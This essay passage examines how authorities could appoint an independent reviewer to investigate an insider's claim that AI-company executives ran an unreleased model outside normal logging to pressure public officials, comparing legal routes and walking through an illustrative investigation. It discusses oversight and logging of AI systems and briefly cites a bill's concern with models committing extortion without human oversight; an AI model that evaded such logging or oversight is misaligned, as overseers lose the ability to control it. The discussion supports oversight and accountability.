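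An adverse report is harder to handle. If the attorney general sues, the evidence can come out in court, where the company can answer it. If the attorney general decides not to sue, a judge should hear from the company before anyone publishes criticism of it.

The reviewer, not the company, should write the public summary. It should cover the allegation, the methods, the scope of the search and the conclusions. The company could check a draft for secrets and factual errors, and have its reply published with it, but could not change the conclusions.

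The summary should also list what the reviewer left out, with the type of information, the reason for each omission and whether it affects the conclusions. "Two pages on server security, which do not affect the result" would tell readers much more than a blacked-out page. Federal agencies already produce a similar list, called a Vaughn index, when they withhold records in a lawsuit. The Siemens case shows why someone should check such descriptions against the documents.

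A judge should do that checking and settle disputes over redactions, a power that OpenAI kept for itself in METR's review. The judge would need clear authority, which Gleeson lacked in the HSBC case. A statute could let a court hear these disputes under seal before anyone has filed a lawsuit. Without such a statute, the company and the authority could agree to accept the decision of a retired judge. Either kind of judge should have to rule quickly, perhaps within two weeks, because BuzzFeed has been trying to get the HSBC report for more than seven years.

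## Could it be done at an AI developer?

As of December 2026, no authority in the United States or the European Union has a power designed for the engineer's case. Some can arrange safety checks on AI models, and others can pursue executives for misconduct. The most practical route is probably for an attorney general to negotiate an agreement with the company under threat of a lawsuit.

### Who could appoint a reviewer

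A state attorney general could ask a court for an injunction that includes a monitor, as New York's did in the Trump case. Under New York's statute, illegal conduct that affects more than one person counts as repeated, so threats against two officials might qualify. But a few screenshots would not be enough to show that the state is likely to win.

Some attorneys general can also prosecute crimes, which lets them ask a judge for a search warrant. The judge needs only probable cause, which is much less than proof, and a detailed sworn statement from a former employee is sometimes enough. A warrant gives the company no time to delete anything, but the people who carry out the search work for the accuser, and news of it would amount to a public accusation.

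The European Commission has the clearest power to send in technical experts. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act (2024) lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check whether its developer is complying with the act, if the developer's answers do not show this, or to investigate a systemic risk to the EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts for this and demand access to the model, including its source code. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to use this power and to fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

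The Commission can use Article 92 without a prior finding. But the article is about models rather than executives' messages, so the experts might learn what the model could do but not how the two executives had used it. It is also doubtful whether the act covers a model that an American company uses only internally.

In the United States, the main proposal is a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, which was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill itself, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require the largest developers to hire a licensed independent verifier. The requirement would apply to companies that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The verifier could see unredacted records, question staff and examine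 systems, including models used only internally. It would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months.

That access would suit the engineer's case, but the verifier would be looking for catastrophic risks. The bill defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Extortion is on the list of relevant conduct, but only if the model commits it with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention". That would exclude two executives using a model to threaten officials, because they would be overseeing it.

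The engineer could try another part of the bill, which would let members of the public confidentially report a "critical safety incident", a term which includes unauthorised access to a model's weights. After such an incident, the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment. The executives would presumably reply that they had authorised the access. Officials could also ignore the report, because the bill requires them to review developers' reports but not the public's.

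Under the bill, state attorneys general who opted in would receive redacted assessment reports and could sue a developer that denied its verifier access, but they could not order an assessment. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own outside audits for catastrophic risk, though it would leave general laws such as New York's fraud statute in force.

A Connecticut law allows the state's consumer protection department to approve up to five organisations for a pilot programme, which will test whether third parties can check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The legislature's summary doesn't mention a power to send a verifier into a company after an allegation. The law requires the attorney general, if funds allow, to set up a technology fellowship with a nonprofit, which could bring in staff who understand computing logs. It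 also protects employees of advanced AI developers who make certain reports, according to the law firm alert *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law*.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and that developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) objects that evaluators could certify themselves. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft is about catastrophic risk. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws, and its head of federal affairs said that the draft omits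 some things the company would like to see passed. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his statement in full.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, comes closer to what the engineer needs. It would let a whistleblower's disclosure trigger a "for-cause examination", conducted at first by government examiners. The rules would apply to a model no matter who was using it, and the listed risks include harmful manipulation. The examiners would still be checking the developer's safety practices rather than investigating a crime, but they would almost certainly have to ask why a model had run without being logged.

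Finally, a company can agree to be inspected. Anthropic gave METR's team company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk staff, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A resident team might hear about an unlogged cluster from an employee. But its job is to assess models and safety practices, and Anthropic can make it remove privileged legal material from its reports, so an agreement to investigate executives would need different terms.

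| Route | Status in December 2026 | Who would choose the reviewer | Would it reach the engineer's allegation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general's lawsuit | Available | A judge | Yes, but the evidence is probably too weak |
| Article 92 of the EU's AI Act | In force since August | The European Commission | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act | A bill in Congress | The developer, from licensed verifiers | Only if the runs counted as a critical safety incident |
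| Connecticut's pilot | Enacted | Typically the developer, from approved verifiers | No |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Under revision | The developer | No |
| ARI's for-cause examination | A proposal | The government | Probably |
| The company's consent | Available | Whoever the agreement names | Yes, if the terms cover it |

### The argument for an interim review

The argument for sending a technical reviewer into an AI developer has five premises:

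1. Some allegations cannot be settled from outside the company.
2. A false public accusation does serious harm, and so does inaction on a true allegation.
3. A reviewer with access can tell true allegations from false ones well enough to help.
4. The reviewer can be independent and can keep the company's secrets.
5. Someone can lawfully appoint the reviewer on evidence short of proof.

If all five premises are true, an authority with a serious but unproven allegation should usually seek an interim review before accusing the company or dropping the matter. A legislature could make the fifth premise true by passing a law. The third depends on what records exist and how good the reviewers are, and a law can improve those only slowly.

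### Warning the company

The engineer's allegation fits the first premise well, because a cloud provider's records might show that some chips were busy but not what the executives asked the model to do. But an inspection warns the people under investigation, who could delete the prompts before the reviewer arrives.

The authority can reduce this risk by getting records from other companies first and by having an expert copy the developer's logs before anyone argues about who may read them. It can also approach directors who do not report to the accused executives. Deleting records after a formal demand to keep them can be a crime, and a court can hold the deletion against the company.

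None of this helps if the executives deleted the prompts months ago or if nobody else on the board has any power. The argument may then fail even if its first premise is true, because nobody could settle the allegation from inside the company either. An authority with good evidence that executives are destroying records should seek a warrant instead of an agreement.

### Review as a reason to delay

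The second premise makes an interim review attractive as a middle course, but officials might also like it because it lets them postpone a difficult decision while saying that an expert is looking into the matter. Customers who said RBS had mistreated them had to wait while Promontory took more than two and a half years to finish its report on the bank. A company could also use a review to cause delay, by arguing that a court should not act until the reviewer has finished.

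A review therefore needs an end date, and the authority should remain free to sue at any time. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders can stop a company from using a dangerous model, but a provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days, and a final one after 90 days unless the Commerce Secretary made a new finding. ARI would allow an emergency order to last only 72 hours before the government had to ask a court to extend it. An interim review restricts a company less than these orders do, so it could reasonably last longer than a provisional order, perhaps 60 days, with a judge's permission required for more.

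The harm from waiting also depends on the allegation. If the executives are threatening officials now, each week of delay gives them another chance to influence a vote or a contract. The agreement could require the company to shut off the unreleased model for everyone during the review, though an innocent company would lose some research time. The reviewer should also report any evidence of a continuing threat immediately, rather than in the final report.

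### False comfort

People might conclude from a clean report that nothing happened when the reviewer had missed the wrongdoing. In the earlier illustration, nearly one in ten cleared companies was guilty. The company would also have a strong incentive to describe the report as an exoneration. Official certificates carry the same risk, and in Connecticut a verifier's certificate will help a company defend itself in court.

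Good access does not always produce a clear answer. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. A reviewer would find it much easier to establish whether a particular job ran on a particular night than why two executives wanted it to run.

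Even so, the third premise requires only that the review give the attorney general better evidence than the screenshot and denial they would otherwise have. A moderately reliable report is useful if officials treat it as a reason to investigate further or to stop, not as a verdict. The agreement could forbid the company to quote the conclusion without the list of systems and dates the reviewer checked.

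### Too few qualified reviewers

Supporters of outside checks admit that few organisations can do them. ARI says that no healthy market in independent verifiers exists. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) makes a similar point about certified assessors. It suggests that, with only about five leading developers, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

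METR is the best-known candidate, but Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, has close social ties to Anthropic's employees and can stay only as long as Anthropic lets it. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

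Money may now be less of a constraint, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. METR also reported that year that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. It believes they got no sensitive information, but an AI developer's lawyers would raise both incidents before letting any outsider copy the developer's logs.

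The shortage matters less for investigating one allegation than for running a national system of audits. A single review might need five or six people, most of whom would not have to know how to test an advanced model. Forensic accountants, cloud engineers and investigators of computer break-ins already compare logs and trace deleted files. An authority could hire them from outside the AI industry and add one or two model specialists, who would disclose any social ties. The team could work on the company's premises, so a theft from the reviewer's own office would reveal little.

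This solution would work for only a few cases at a time. If insiders made similar allegations at three companies in the same month, there might not be enough model specialists, and those still available would probably have worked for at least one of the companies.

### A partisan or implicated government

Officials can use an interim review to get inside a company without having to prove anything, and a hostile government could use one to punish an opponent or learn its secrets. Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows why a developer might fear this.

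Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

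In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The appeals court's majority, by contrast, accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

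The two rulings can both stand because they involved different laws. Together they suggest that a company's protection against a hostile government may depend on which law the government uses. The appeals court's reasoning is especially worrying for interim reviews. Every AI developer can influence its own models, so a government could use the same argument to justify inspecting any developer.

There have been other disputes about the government's motives. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) wrote that whether this was wise depended on whom one believed about how serious a vulnerability was. A credible independent reviewer could have helped judge that. But if the Commerce Department had chosen the reviewer, people who distrusted its motives would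 have had reason to distrust the review too.

The government might also be involved in the alleged misconduct. One of the officials under pressure might work for the attorney general, or a federal agency might have asked the executives to run the model secretly. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a verifier might have no mandate to examine such an arrangement.

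The best protection is to separate the official who makes the allegation from the person who appoints the reviewer. A judge could choose the reviewer, limit the questions and withhold the raw evidence from the attorney general unless the reviewer found support for the allegation. The company could argue at the start that the request was retaliation, and the judge could require a sworn statement of the allegation's source. Allowing both state and federal authorities to request a review also helps, because one may be willing to act when the other is compromised.

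These protections depend on the judge, and judges often defer to the government when it invokes national security. Requiring the company's consent protects the company more, because it can refuse a reviewer it believes is being used against it for political reasons, but a guilty company can refuse too. The fifth premise is currently the weakest, because the attorney general probably lacks the evidence for a court order and without one can get a reviewer only if the company agrees.

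### The engineer's allegation, day by day

Suppose the attorney general has powers like New York's, the developer rents some of its computers, and its board includes directors who do not work for the two executives. The dates below are illustrative and fairly optimistic.

On day 1, investigators interview the engineer under oath and collect the original screenshot files. They record details the images do not show, such as the name of the group of machines, and ask which officials the executives were trying to influence. If any of those officials has ties to the attorney general's office, the attorney general hands the case to an outside lawyer.

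On day 3, the office subpoenas the cloud provider and the firm that runs the developer's login system. Federal privacy law restricts what a provider may disclose without a warrant or court order, so the office asks for billing and session records rather than prompts. It asks both firms not to tell the developer, though they may refuse. Suppose the records arrive on day 9 and show that 16 chips were busy on the night in the screenshot. This makes the engineer more credible, but an honest security test could produce the same records.

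On day 10, the attorney general's staff hand the independent directors a letter and a draft agreement for a confidential review. The letter demands that the company stop deleting records and, within 48 hours, let a forensic expert copy the scheduling records, access logs and change history of the logging software. It also warns that the attorney general may otherwise go to court, where the allegation would probably become public.

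The directors have good reasons to accept. If the allegation is false, they can answer it without publicity. If it is true and they did not know, they need to find out before they become responsible for hiding it. If they refuse, the attorney general can ask a judge to order them to preserve the records. The provider's data and the engineer's sworn statement might be enough for that order, even if they could not justify appointing a monitor.

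If the directors agree, the expert copies the logs on day 12 and gives the sealed copy to a retired judge whom both sides trust. The company also suspends the two executives' rights to change its computer systems. It does the same for several other senior staff so that the suspension does not identify the suspects.

The two sides sign the full agreement on day 17. A week of negotiation is ambitious, but OpenAI and METR's investigators reached their agreement eight days after OpenAI announced its role in the attack on Hugging Face. The retired judge will choose the reviewer, approve the budget and settle disputes about secrets. The company will pay through an account that the judge controls. The agreement lists three questions:

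- Did the unreleased model run outside the company's normal logging?
- Who ran it, and who approved the runs?
- Did anyone use it to put pressure on public officials?

The agreement also allows employees to answer the reviewer's questions and lets the reviewer search the executives' work messages from the relevant dates. Both sides promise not to publicise the review, and the attorney general keeps the right to sue.

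The reviewer starts on day 20 with the sealed logs and the provider's records. By day 30 the team has compared the jobs with the prompt logs and can probably answer the first question. It then interviews the junior staff who run the scheduling system, and on day 36 it interviews the executives separately.

The executives produce a written approval for a confidential security test. The reviewer has to date the document, find out whether anyone else knew about the test, and check whether any surviving prompts look like test questions.

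If the approval predates the screenshots, a security engineer remembers the test, and the surviving prompts match it, the reviewer can report that the runs took place but that the evidence supports an innocent explanation. The attorney general closes the case without naming the company.

If the file's history shows that an executive wrote the approval on day 11, the day after the letter arrived, the reviewer has strong evidence of concealment. That still does not prove that anyone threatened an official. But if the prompts also ask for damaging facts about officials who were deciding the company's business, the attorney general can sue with evidence much closer to what Engoron had when he appointed the Trump monitor.

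The reviewer might also find the runs but no prompts, no useful messages and an approval whose date is uncertain. This may well be the most common result, because people who switch off logging seldom leave a clear record of their purpose.

Whatever the result, on day 50 the company receives the draft findings and the important evidence on both sides. It has a week to reply, and the reviewer delivers the final report to the retired judge, the attorney general and the independent directors on day 60. Even if the purpose of the runs is still unknown, the attorney general knows when they happened and which accounts started them, and can interview the officials in private about those dates.
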